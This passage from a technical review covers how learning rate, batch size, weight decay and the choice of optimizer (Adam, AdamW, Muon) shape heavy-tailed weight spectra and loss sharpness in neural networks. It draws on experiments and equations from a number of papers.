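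Other measurements count against noise as the main cause. Adam produced the heavy-tailed spectrum in Wang and colleagues' four-way comparison. RMSProp rescales gradients much as Adam does, yet it gave nearly Gaussian weights for most settings in the regression experiments of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that batch size had very little effect on the tail index of the gradient noise. That result is weaker evidence, because light-tailed gradient noise can still produce heavy-tailed weights.

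### Large steps without noise

Kothapalli and colleagues removed gradient noise by training on the full dataset at every step. They used the same kind of tanh network and softplus teacher as the four-way comparison, at the same size. They trained only the first layer, then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

#### Why Adam needs a much smaller learning rate

After one step of gradient descent, the spectrum was almost unchanged at η = 0.1 and had an outlier at η = 2000. With Adam, an outlier appeared at η between about 0.1 and 1, and the spectrum began to split into two parts at η = 10.

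The difference comes from how Adam scales its first update. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. At the first step both averages contain only one gradient G, so the size of each entry cancels and only its sign remains:

update = η · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · sign(G),

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor in front of sign(G) is 3.16. (This version of Adam omits the usual correction for starting both averages at zero, which would make the factor 1.)

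Ba and colleagues showed that the first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix with entries pᵢqⱼ. The signs of these entries, sign(pᵢ)sign(qⱼ), also form a rank-one matrix. Its entries are all ±1, so its only nonzero singular value is √(hd), for width h and input dimension d. Accordingly, Kothapalli and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm of Adam's first update, before multiplication by η, are both of order √(hd).

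In their simulations, the two norms were about 2.62√(hd) and 3.16√(hd). The norms would be equal if sign(G) had exactly rank one, so the approximation is good but not perfect. The proof requires every sign to match the rank-one matrix, but the ratio of the norms, 0.83, suggests that 8% or 9% of the signs differ, if the mismatches are scattered at random.

These numbers are enough to estimate the learning rate at which the outlier should appear. For a Gaussian matrix of this size, the BBP threshold for an added rank-one matrix is (hd)^(1/4) ≈ 35. The largest singular value of Adam's update is 2.62 × 1225 × η ≈ 3200η, which passes 35 at η ≈ 0.011. For gradient descent, it is about 0.017η, ignoring the network's initial output, and passes 35 at η ≈ 2100. Both estimates fit the experiments. Adam's threshold learning rate is about 200,000 times smaller because the gradient entries are tiny and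 Adam replaces them with numbers of order 1.

#### From outlier to tail

With more steps, the outlier spread into the bulk. At η = 0.2, Adam created an outlier at step 1, the bulk edge began to dissolve by step 5, and a tail started to form around step 50. How long this took depended strongly on η. Kothapalli and colleagues inspected the spectra at only a few steps, so the table gives a range of steps for each learning rate.

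| Adam's η | Outlier after one step | Last check without a tail | First check with a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | step 1 | step 10 |
| 0.1 | yes | step 100 | step 10,000 |
| 0.01 | no | step 10,000 | step 1,000,000 |

When the tail appears depends on η itself, not only on η multiplied by the number of steps. At η = 1 the tail had appeared by the time this product reached 10, but at η = 0.01 it was still missing when the product reached 100.

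Kothapalli and colleagues suggest that the updates gradually stop reinforcing the outlier. After one step at η = 1, the leading singular vectors of W almost coincide with those of the update. By step 10, the overlap is spread over many singular vectors, so the updates change many singular values. In one gradient descent run at η = 2000, the largest eigenvalue dropped by a factor of about ten between steps 5 and 6, as its eigenvector lost alignment with the update. But the theorem covers only the first step, and they do not derive the later tail or its exponent.

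They also found tails after ten full-batch Adam steps at η = 0.01 in VGG-11 and ResNet18 networks trained on small images. This rate is large relative to the initial weights, which in standard software are typically around one over the square root of the number of inputs, or 0.03 for 1000 inputs. In the NTK parameterisation, where weights start at around 1, an Adam step of the same relative size would need η ≈ 0.3.

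#### The useful range

For Adam, the useful learning rates η in this setting ranged from about 0.01 to 1. With 8000 training examples and ten steps, test loss improved as η increased over this range, while the Hill exponent stayed between 2 and 2.5 and tended to fall. Above η = 100, the exponent dropped below 1.8, but predictions no longer improved as the tails grew heavier.

The lower end of this range is hard to interpret. At η = 0.01, the spectrum had no visible tail even after 10,000 steps, yet its Hill exponent was already between 2 and 2.5 after ten steps. A cutoff near the median would explain this, because with that cutoff an untrained matrix of the same shape has an exponent of 2.45. An exponent in the "good" range would not by itself show that a tail exists.

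The useful range also depends on the task and the training procedure. When the teacher used tanh instead of softplus, test loss began to rise at about η = 0.1, and an exponent near 2 was associated with worse predictions. Rescaling W to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step widened the range to between 0.01 and 100. Raising the label noise from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the test loss but did not visibly change the spectrum.

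#### How long the tail takes to appear

*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* turns the time until a tail appears into a measured quantity. A run counts as heavy-tailed once it passes four tests together: a Hill exponent between 1.4 and 3, an acceptable Kolmogorov-Smirnov score, not too much of the spectrum in the largest eigenvalues, and an effective rank above that of the outlier-only state. This avoids relying on a single exponent. Across full-batch Adam runs with d between 200 and 1000, the time τ until a tail appeared roughly followed

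τ ≈ C Δ^(−0.63) d^(0.77),

where Δ is the distance between the outlier and the bulk edge after the first step. Doubling this gap shortens the wait by about 35%, while doubling the dimension lengthens it by about 70%. The fit accounts for 68% of the variation among runs that developed a tail. A separate analysis that included the runs without one also favoured a formula with both Δ and d.

The outlier alone is not enough to produce a heavy tail. The paper proves that if every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, Adam's updates stay essentially rank one and cannot spread the outlier into a tail, so the gradients must change direction during training. In the experiments, sign gradient descent, which updates every weight by ±η, never met the criterion. Its first step is the same as Adam's up to a constant, so the later steps must matter. Ordinary gradient descent never met the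 criterion either, although Kothapalli and colleagues saw heavy tails with it at η = 2000. The two studies used different criteria and different sets of learning rates, which may explain the disagreement.

An initial outlier may not be necessary either. In a small test on images of digits, networks trained with Adam at the highest learning rates developed heavy-tailed spectra even though no eigenvalue had left the bulk after the first step. The formula for τ cannot describe these runs, because it predicts that no tail ever appears when Δ = 0.

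### Structure in the task

The third explanation is that trained weights inherit a power law from what they learn. In the simplest case, the linear model of Park and colleagues, a student matrix W converges to a teacher matrix W*. Suppose the k-th singular value of W* is 1/√k, so that W* no longer has rank one. The eigenvalues of WᵀW then approach 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The number of eigenvalues above λ is about 1/λ, so their density falls as λ^(−2) and α = 2. If the singular values fall as k^(−s), the same calculation gives α = 1 + 1/(2s).

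In this model, α does not depend on the learning rate once training has converged. The model assumes that the data determine the whole matrix and that the task has directions of many strengths. Both assumptions are more plausible for a language model that predicts tens of thousands of tokens than for a network with one output.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) uses random matrix models to study why heavy tails appear often in machine learning. It treats them as a possible case of universality, which in this field means that a large system's statistics depend on a few overall parameters and not on its details. This would explain why networks with very different architectures have similar spectra.

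Task structure is not necessary for a heavy-tailed spectrum. Kothapalli and colleagues used inputs that varied equally in all directions and a teacher that depended on only one direction, so the weights could not have gotten a power law from either. Task structure alone also does not determine the spectrum in ordinary networks. Martin and Mahoney trained a small AlexNet on the same task at different batch sizes, and its spectrum ranged from random-like to heavy-tailed.

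### Observations that separate the explanations

The full-batch Adam experiments are the clearest test so far because they had no gradient noise and almost no task structure. They show that large steps alone can produce spectra that look heavy-tailed, but not that large steps are the usual cause, because ordinary training often combines large steps, gradient noise and task structure.

Noise is a more plausible cause of heavy tails under plain SGD. When Wang and colleagues trained both layers to convergence with full-batch gradient descent, no learning rate produced a heavy tail, although SGD produced one in another of their networks. Kothapalli and colleagues did get heavy tails with gradient descent, but at η = 2000, far above the stability limit of about 290 for this kind of network. They could use that rate because they took only a few steps with the output weights fixed, then refitted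 those weights.

Changing η and the batch size together would separate the effects of noise and step size better than Martin and Mahoney's experiment does. If the ratio of η to batch size stays fixed and batches are small, the regression theory predicts almost the same tail in the weights. If large steps are the cause, the tail should become heavier as η increases. If task structure is the cause, the tail should change little, provided every run converges.

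Shuffling the entries of a trained weight matrix keeps every value but destroys the correlations between them, which can show where the spectrum's heavy tail comes from. The tail should survive if it comes from extreme individual weights, as the noise explanation requires, but if it is built from many learned directions, shuffling should leave something close to a Marchenko-Pastur bulk. Martin and Mahoney shuffled a layer of their small AlexNet trained with batches of 16 and obtained a good Marchenko-Pastur fit, so the layer's outliers came from correlations. This is only indirect evidence about heavy-tailed networks, because the layer had outliers but not yet a heavy tail.

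## Batch size, weight decay and the optimizer

The effect of the learning rate η on the spectrum depends on the batch size B, the weight decay and the optimizer. Batch size determines how noisy each step is, and weight decay determines how long past steps continue to affect the weights. The optimizer determines how each step is divided among the singular directions of a weight matrix.

### Batch size and the noise scale

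Suppose the gradient of one weight varies between examples with variance s². Its average over a batch of B independent examples has variance s²/B. SGD multiplies this average by η, so each step adds noise of variance η²s²/B to the weight. To compare runs at different learning rates, measure training time as η times the number of steps, since for small steps this product determines how far the average gradient carries the weights. One unit of time then takes 1/η steps. If the noise is independent between steps, the variances add up to

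(1/η) · η²s²/B = (η/B)s².

A run with η = 0.1 and B = 32 has the same noise per unit of time as a run with η = 0.2 and B = 64. This equivalence ends when the larger η makes training unstable. It also does not apply directly to Adam, whose steps do not scale with the gradient.

### Why noise pushes singular values apart

Take a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it. The gap between its two eigenvalues is

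√((a − c)² + 4b²).

If b starts at zero, random changes to it widen the gap between the eigenvalues, whatever their sign. The gap closes only if a equals c and b is zero, and noise rarely produces both at once. In a larger matrix, every pair of eigenvalues repels in this way, and closer pairs repel more strongly. Physicists call the resulting motion Dyson Brownian motion.

Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied it to the eigenvalues xᵢ of WᵀW. One step of SGD changes xᵢ by

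ηKᵢ + (η²/B) Σⱼ gᵢ²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (η/√B) √2 gᵢξᵢ, summed over j ≠ i.

Here Kᵢ is the pull of the average gradient, gᵢ is the strength of the noise and ξᵢ is a standard normal draw. Once pull and noise balance, the distribution of the eigenvalues depends on η and B only through η/B. Two eigenvalues that should be equal end up separated by a distance proportional to √(η/B).

Aarts and colleagues tested this on a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a generative model with one weight matrix between two layers, here of ten units each. The target spectrum, set by the data, included four pairs of equal eigenvalues. They trained 7500 machines at each setting, with η between 0.01 and 0.1 and B between 4 and 64. The average gap within a pair grew in proportion to √(η/B), so the machine could learn the target spectrum exactly only as η/B went to zero. The gaps followed the Wigner surmise, the usual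 distribution of gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues of a random matrix. Under this distribution, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with almost 10% for points placed independently.

The second test used a linear student with a 2 × 2 weight matrix. Mini-batch noise disappeared as the student approached its teacher, because the error on every example went to zero, so Aarts and colleagues added noise to the gradient by hand, with variance A/B in the off-diagonal entries and 2A/B in the diagonal ones. For a teacher with two equal eigenvalues, the predicted gap is √(πηA/B). This is about 0.18 at η = 0.1, A = 1 and B = 10, and quadrupling the batch size halves it. The simulated gaps were about 6% larger than predicted. The need for artificial noise limits the theory, because a large network that fits all its labels under squared loss also has no gradient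 noise left, and so no lasting balance between pull and noise.

Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, then followed the 64 × 16 key matrices in the attention layers of a small GPT-style model with about 210,000 parameters. The gaps matched the Wigner surmise both before and after training, so the match is little evidence of what the model learned. The histograms changed more. The variance of the best-fitting Marchenko-Pastur bulk rose from 1/3 to nearer 1, and between 15% and 25% of the spectrum moved into a tail outside it. Aarts and colleagues did not test the η/B rule on this model because they trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, whose adaptive steps complicate the dependence on η and B.

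### Where the isotropic-noise assumption fails

Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, wrote similar equations for the singular values of an m × n matrix with m ≥ n. They assume isotropic noise, which is independent and equally strong in every entry. If its variance is 2ηD per step, it pushes the singular value σ_k by

ηD [(m − n)/σ_k + Σⱼ 2σ_k/(σ_k² − σⱼ²)], summed over j ≠ k.

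(The printed version has about half this coefficient. The coefficient can be checked on a matrix with one column, whose only singular value is the column's length. Direct calculation for that length gives ηD(m − 1)/σ.) For SGD, D is itself proportional to η/B.

Isotropic noise can widen a random bulk, but it cannot give it outliers or a heavy tail. If the entries of W start as Gaussian draws of variance 1 and independent noise adds 0.5, the result is a Gaussian matrix of variance 1.5. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 times as large and the histogram has the same shape. Olsen and colleagues also derive a long-run density for the singular values, proportional to

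σ^((m−n+1)/2) e^(−cσ²) for some constant c,

and describe its tail as a power law. But the exponential factor falls faster than any power, and in their experiments the fitted curve predicted far too few large singular values. The noise-driven power laws of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues need a different kind of noise, whose strength grows with the weights.

SGD noise is anisotropic. A batch of 32 changes a 1500 × 1000 matrix in at most 32 directions per step, whereas isotropic noise would change all 1000. Olsen and colleagues attribute the errors in their forecasts to this mismatch. They predicted the eight largest singular values of one layer over 800 batches of CIFAR-10 images, and the predictions began to drift after about 300. The method receives the gradient at every step, so its early success mostly supports the gradient term, not the noise term.

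In a small vision Transformer, the gap between the largest and median singular values grew as η rose from 0.001 to 0.1, and shrank again beyond a critical rate. It grew fastest in a feed-forward matrix and slowest in the output layer. Olsen and colleagues attribute the growth to noise, but the experiment varied η with B fixed, so larger steps along the average gradient could also explain it.

### Step size against initial randomness

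A learned direction has to stand out against the random initial weights as well as the gradient noise. Park and colleagues map this competition in their linear model, in which a student matrix copies a rank-one teacher. Let r be the number of outputs per input, and let the initial entries have variance σ_W² divided by the number of inputs. After one step there is an outlier if η exceeds

1/(1 + 1/(r^(1/4)σ_W)).

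For r = 1/2 this threshold is 0.46 at σ_W = 1 and 0.72 at σ_W = 3. A smaller η only delays the outlier, because every step also shrinks the random part of the matrix. The outlier appears after

ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ_W) / (−ln(1 − η))

steps. At σ_W = 1, that means about 6 steps for η = 0.1 and 61 for η = 0.01. At η = 1 the bulk vanishes in a single step, and at larger η the student overshoots.

With limited data, a larger step can also remove an outlier. When there are as many examples as input dimensions, the outlier exists only for a limited range of η. Above that range, the random part grows large enough to absorb the outlier.

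Park and colleagues looked for the same regimes in a ReLU network with one hidden layer that estimates people's ages from photographs. They trained it for 300 epochs on a grid of learning rates and initial variances. Test error was low only in a central region of the grid. In that region, the leading singular vectors of the first layer agreed between runs with different random seeds, which random vectors would be very unlikely to do. They did not agree at small η. They agreed again when η was somewhat too large, but they then resembled the directions in which the photographs vary most, regardless of age.

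This grid matches the linear model only qualitatively. With a fixed limit of 300 epochs, slow learning can look like a failure to learn. In the linear model, the outlier does eventually appear at every η below 1.

### Weight decay rescales the spectrum

In the linear model the data remove the initial randomness. Weight decay removes it whatever the data. From here on, λ is the weight-decay coefficient and not an eigenvalue. AdamW updates a weight matrix as

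W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηu,

where u is Adam's update direction, with entries of size about 1. Suppose that successive updates are uncorrelated with one another, and therefore with W. The mean squared entry w² then changes as

w² ← (1 − ηλ)²w² + η².

The typical weight size w stops changing when w² = η/(2λ − ηλ²), which gives w ≈ √(η/(2λ)). For η = 3×10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, entries settle at a typical size of about 0.039, whatever their initial size. This takes about 1/(ηλ) ≈ 33,000 steps, after which the initial weights have shrunk to 37% of their original size. After 100,000 steps they have shrunk to 5%, and almost nothing remains of the initial bulk.

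*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) derives the same weight size for AdamW with momentum. Setting β₁ = 0.9 makes each update about 4.4 times smaller, but it also makes successive updates point in similar directions, and the two effects cancel. For SGD with momentum, the size depends on the fourth root of η/λ. The SGD result assumes normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a fixed size, so that larger weights have smaller gradients. Doubling η enlarges the weights by 41% under AdamW but only by 19% under SGD.

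The size of the entries determines only the Frobenius norm of W. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the whole spectrum in LLaMA-style language models of width 512, trained with AdamW at a constant η after a short warm-up. Doubling λ divided all the singular values by about √2, while increasing η and λ by the same factor left them nearly unchanged. The spectrum was therefore proportional to √(η/λ) and kept almost the same shape. Because no single number describes a whole spectrum, they judged its shape from plots averaged over layers.

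Such a rescaled spectrum can easily pass for a reshaped one. If every singular value doubles, many of them lie beyond the edge of the initial bulk, although no direction has grown relative to the others. One safeguard is the stable rank,

‖W‖_F² / σ_max²,

where σ_max is the largest singular value. It is about 300 for the untrained 1500 × 1000 matrix and 1 for any rank-one matrix, and multiplying W by a constant does not change it. The tail exponent is unaffected too, if the cutoff scales with the spectrum.

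Fan and colleagues found that, at fixed η/λ, the largest singular value of a d × d weight matrix grows as about d^0.75. In a random matrix with independent entries of fixed size it grows as d^0.5, so the stable shape is not simply that of a random matrix. One possible reason is that updates are partly correlated. In the example above, a component of u that never changed would accumulate to 1/λ = 10, about 260 times the random size of 0.039. The extra structure does not have to come from the data, since a two-layer network with random inputs and random gradient signals in place of a loss showed the same growth.

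The scale of the spectrum also seems to matter little for the loss. When Fan and colleagues varied η and λ separately, the best η fell as λ rose, and the final losses at these best pairs were almost identical. Across these pairs, ηλ stays roughly constant while η/λ changes, so the models' spectra should differ considerably in scale.

### When weight decay lowers the rank

Weight decay can reshape a spectrum as well. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, study SGD with a penalty λ‖W‖², which multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ at every step. After n further steps,

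W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} + the sum of the last n gradient updates.

Each update of a fully connected layer has a rank of at most B, so this sum has a rank of at most nB. The old weights fade exponentially, and n can be chosen to make their share smaller than any tolerance ε. Once the norm of W has settled, W/‖W‖ is therefore within ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

For a convolutional layer, the bound is multiplied by the number of image patches the layer processes. The bound does not depend on the data or the layer's width. It falls when η or λ rises or when B falls, and it is infinite without weight decay.

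The bound is very loose. For a network of width 10,000 trained with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, it gives a rank of about 7100 at the crude tolerance of ε = 0.3. With the more common values B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, and with ε = 0.1, it gives 3.8 million, which is far above the maximum possible rank of 10,000.

The trends it suggests did appear in experiments. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and counted the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. The average count was lower when η or λ was larger or B was smaller. Without weight decay, the batch size had little effect. Smaller batches also mean more steps in 500 epochs, so part of the batch-size effect may come from weight decay being applied more times.

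*Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves a much stricter result under a much stronger assumption. If the gradient of a two-layer network, including weight decay, is zero on every batch of some fixed size, the weight matrix W has rank at most two. Swapping one example in a batch for another leaves the batch gradient at zero, so all examples have the same gradient, and W is proportional to that gradient, which has low rank. SGD seldom reaches such a point exactly, but the paper also shows that W is close to rank two when all the batch gradients are small.

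The scale of the weights depends on the ratio η/λ, while the rank bound depends on the product ηλ. Changing η and λ together can therefore affect one and not the other.

| Change | Weight size under AdamW | Steps until old weights fade | Rank bound under SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| η and λ both doubled | unchanged | a quarter | a quarter |
| η doubled, λ halved | doubled | unchanged | unchanged |
| λ doubled | divided by √2 | halved | halved |
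| B doubled | unchanged | unchanged | doubled |

The rank bound does not apply to AdamW, because it divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, which can raise the gradient's rank. The nearly constant shape that Fan and colleagues saw is therefore consistent with the falling ranks under SGD.

### Muon and flatter updates

Muon makes all the singular values of a weight matrix's update equal. If the running average of the gradients has the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, SGD with momentum adds a multiple of M to the weights. Muon instead adds a multiple of UVᵀ, which keeps the singular directions of M but sets every singular value to 1. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, since a full decomposition at every step would be too slow. The version that *Spectral Allocation* (2026) uses multiplies UVᵀ by η√(outputs/inputs).

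Suppose M has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. SGD moves W 100 times as far along the first singular direction as along the third, while Muon moves it equally far along all three. *Muonᵖ* (2026) argues that equalising the singular values discards too much information for some applications, and raises them to a fractional power instead. Adam equalises the magnitudes of the update's entries rather than its singular values, so its first step can be almost rank one.

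Muon should keep the weight spectrum flatter, since no single direction dominates an update. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the largest singular value of a square W cannot stay above 1/λ, because at each step it gains at most η and loses a fraction ηλ of its value. Flat updates can still add up to an uneven matrix, because a direction that recurs at every step grows in proportion to the number of steps, while one whose sign is random grows only as the square root of that number.

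*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) proves a one-step version of this expectation. It considers updates of bounded size that follow the gradient's singular directions and do not depend on the current weight spectrum. Under assumptions about how the gradient and weights align, the update with equal singular values gives the largest first-order increase in the entropy of the weight spectrum.

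Most measurements agree with the prediction:

- *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) compared the query, key and value matrices of a LLaMA model with 0.5 billion parameters. Their singular values looked regularised after training with Muon but not with AdamW.
- *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found flatter spectra with Muon from the start of Transformer training, averaged over ten random seeds. Adam's spectra fluctuated more and depended strongly on the seed.
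- *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) trained three architectures to classify three-dimensional shapes. Muon gave a higher stable rank than Adam in most layers.

The pattern does not hold in every setting. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. In a small vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the rank did not collapse under AdamW, which performed better than Muon. The paper suggests that flat updates help only when a task needs many directions to stay active.

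A fair comparison also requires tuning η separately for each optimizer. Wang and colleagues obtained all three spectral shapes with Adam alone, so one badly chosen η could create or hide a difference. With the same η, an Adam step on a 1000 × 1000 matrix has a Frobenius norm of roughly 1000η, and a Muon step about 32η. Using ten seeds controls for the initial weights but not for the choice of η. The Shakespeare and CIFAR-10 comparison matched the architecture and training budget, and the LLaMA and three-dimensional shape comparisons used finished checkpoints, but neither approach controls for η either. These measurements are therefore better evidence for the direction of Muon's effect than for its size.

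*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) avoids the problem in its theoretical analysis by comparing optimizers at equal loss. In a simplified model, it proves that Muon reaches a higher effective rank than Adam at every loss below the initial one. Effective rank is another measure of how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread. Muon also reaches a higher effective rank than gradient descent, but the proof covers only losses above a certain level.

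*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) modifies Muon to equalise only the singular values of each update that lie above or below a threshold. Equalising the largest ones was enough to keep the weight spectrum stable, because it stops a few directions from dominating. The paper concludes that a flat weight spectrum does not drive the loss, since AdamW performed well even though its weights collapsed to low rank.

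## Changing the learning rate over time and across layers

In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) has a ceiling of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a schedule that changes η also moves the ceiling. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 20 to 200. Warmup, a gradual increase in η at the start of training, lowers it. If η rises linearly from zero to 0.1 over 1000 steps, the ceiling is 200 at step 100, 40 at step 500 and 20 at step 1000. The sharpness tends to follow these changes quickly, but the weights can keep traces of an earlier learning rate for much longer.

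### Warmup

*A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 without its usual normalisation layers. At η = 0.1, training diverged within three steps. When η rose linearly to 0.1 over 1000 steps, the sharpness fell steadily and training succeeded. In several of the paper's networks, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warmup, whether the warmup was short or long. Each time η slightly exceeded the current stability limit, a brief instability, similar to a small catapult, moved the weights to a flatter region.

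The learning rate has to increase gradually because a single catapult can reduce the sharpness only by a limited amount. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) trained a fully connected network with a target rate 16 times its initial stability limit. Training diverged when it started at that rate, but a warmup of 64 steps was enough to reach it.

Kalra and Barkeshli distinguish two kinds of warmup, depending on what the sharpness would do at a very small learning rate:

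- If it would rise, as in networks with a small initial output (including those in μP), it meets the falling ceiling and then stays near it for the rest of the warmup.
- If it would fall, as in many networks with the standard parameterisation, η has to catch up with it. Training then goes through a few separate catapults, or none if the warmup is long enough.

With Adam, the preconditioned sharpness starts high in both cases because some of the first gradients are almost zero and Adam divides by them. In two full-batch examples, it started near 10⁵ and 10⁶, roughly 8 and 26 times the limits at the target learning rates. Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the starting value by changing how Adam initialises its average of squared gradients. This change gave benefits similar to those of warmup, which supports their explanation.

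In wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 100,000 steps, test accuracy depended much more on the target learning rate than on the length of the warmup. A longer warmup helped mainly by making higher target rates usable. Adam benefited more than SGD. A large early catapult fills Adam's running average with large squared gradients, which keep its steps small long after the gradients have shrunk.

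### Decay

Lowering η lets the sharpness of language models rise again, as in the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, trained GPT-style models using AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which holds η constant between warmup and a final decay. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near its ceiling during the stable phase and rose again during the decay. Weight decay barely affects this ceiling, changing it from 2/η to 2/η − λ, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. At η = 3×10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this lowers a ceiling of about 6667 by 0.1.

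Computing Hessian eigenvalues is too expensive for the largest models, so Kalra and colleagues measured a substitute, the critical sharpness 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. Finding η_c takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In the open language model OLMo-2 7B, the critical sharpness fell early in pre-training and then rose until the end. The cosine schedule had by then lowered the learning rate η to about 19% of its peak, which raised the ceiling 2/η by a factor of about 5.4. The critical sharpness kept rising during a further stage in which η fell linearly to zero.

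For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient. It can therefore rise when the gradient turns towards steeper directions, even if no eigenvalue grows. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) estimated the largest eigenvalue itself in two smaller models, and it rose during the decay in both a language model with 160 million parameters and an image classifier with 334,000.

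The loss falls quickly during the same phase. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss surface to a river valley. At a high learning rate the weights bounce between the valley walls while they move downstream, and lowering η lets them settle towards the river. In a quadratic model where the gradient across the valley has noise of variance s², SGD's oscillation adds about ηs²/4 to the average loss when η is well below the stability limit. This extra loss doesn't depend on the curvature, so cutting η tenfold removes about 90% of it even if the walls become steeper.

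Belloni and colleagues found the valley shape in both of their models by measuring the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints late in the stable phase, but it fell all the way along the line from the start of the decay to its end.

Decay may also be a drawback if the model will be trained further. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for omitting it from pre-training when fine-tuning follows.

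### Weight spectra under a schedule

Few studies have measured weight spectra in language models trained with cosine or WSD schedules, and even fewer have measured kernel spectra. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, divided the singular values of each weight matrix by their sum, and measured how much this normalised spectrum changed at each step. In the smallest model, the change peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss fell much more slowly.

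All three schedules that Zhang and colleagues tested affected this measure. When they cut η tenfold after 10,200 steps and again after 15,300, the change per step dropped immediately and the loss began to fall faster. Under WSD, the change per step fell along with η during the decay, and under a cosine schedule it fell gradually.

Much of this pattern follows from step size. One update changes a weight matrix by an amount proportional to η, so cutting η tenfold should make the spectrum change roughly a tenth as fast even if training is otherwise the same. Dividing the measured change by η would show whether anything besides step size contributed. Zhang and colleagues also caution that slower change does not necessarily mean better performance. Weight decay and Muon both lowered the final loss, but weight decay made the spectrum change faster, while Muon made it change about ten times more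 slowly than Adam did.

They also compare each checkpoint with the end of training using cosine similarity, and report that the spectrum approaches its final shape long before the weights reach their final values. But cosine similarity tends to be high between any two spectra, because singular values are never negative. A large square Gaussian matrix and a matrix whose singular values are all equal have very different spectra, yet the cosine similarity between their lists of singular values is about 0.85. The cosine similarity between two independent random weight matrices is close to zero. The spectrum may well settle first, but the gap between the two curves exaggerates how much earlier it does.

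A short learning-rate decay phase may leave most of the weight spectrum unchanged. In the earlier AdamW example, with η = 3×10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks old weights by only 7% while η falls linearly to zero over 5000 steps. New updates can still reshape the spectrum, but only if they keep pointing in similar directions.

### Does the early learning rate leave a lasting mark?

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, propose that η and the batch size B affect the rest of training through an early event. While the sharpness S is rising, SGD reaches a point where it is no longer stable along the top Hessian eigenvector. They call this the break-even point. If the curvature along this eigenvector has variance s² between examples, and B is much smaller than the training set, it occurs when

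(1 − ηS)² + η²s²/B = 1.

Solving for the sharpness gives

S = 1/η + √(1/η² − s²/B),

which approaches 2/η when s²/B is small. A larger η or a smaller B lowers it. For η = 0.1 and s = 40, the break-even sharpness is 19.4 at B = 128 but only 10 at B = 16.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the idea on several architectures, including a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. They measured both the Hessian and the covariance matrix of the gradients, which describes how gradients vary between batches.

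| Highest value during training | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 26.27 | 211.17 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance | 0.68 | 3.30 |
| Smallest nonzero eigenvalue divided by the largest | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Both sharpness values are slightly above 2/η, which is 20 for the larger learning rate and 200 for the smaller. The last row measures conditioning, meaning how evenly the variation spreads over directions. The larger learning rate gave better conditioning, but the estimate uses only 25 batch gradients, so it covers at most 24 directions.

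Smaller batches had a similar effect. The sum of the covariance eigenvalues peaked at 5.56 when the network trained with a batch size of 10 and at 10.86 with a batch size of 100. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the covariance with batches of 128 in both cases, so the training batch size must have changed the region of weight space that the network reached.

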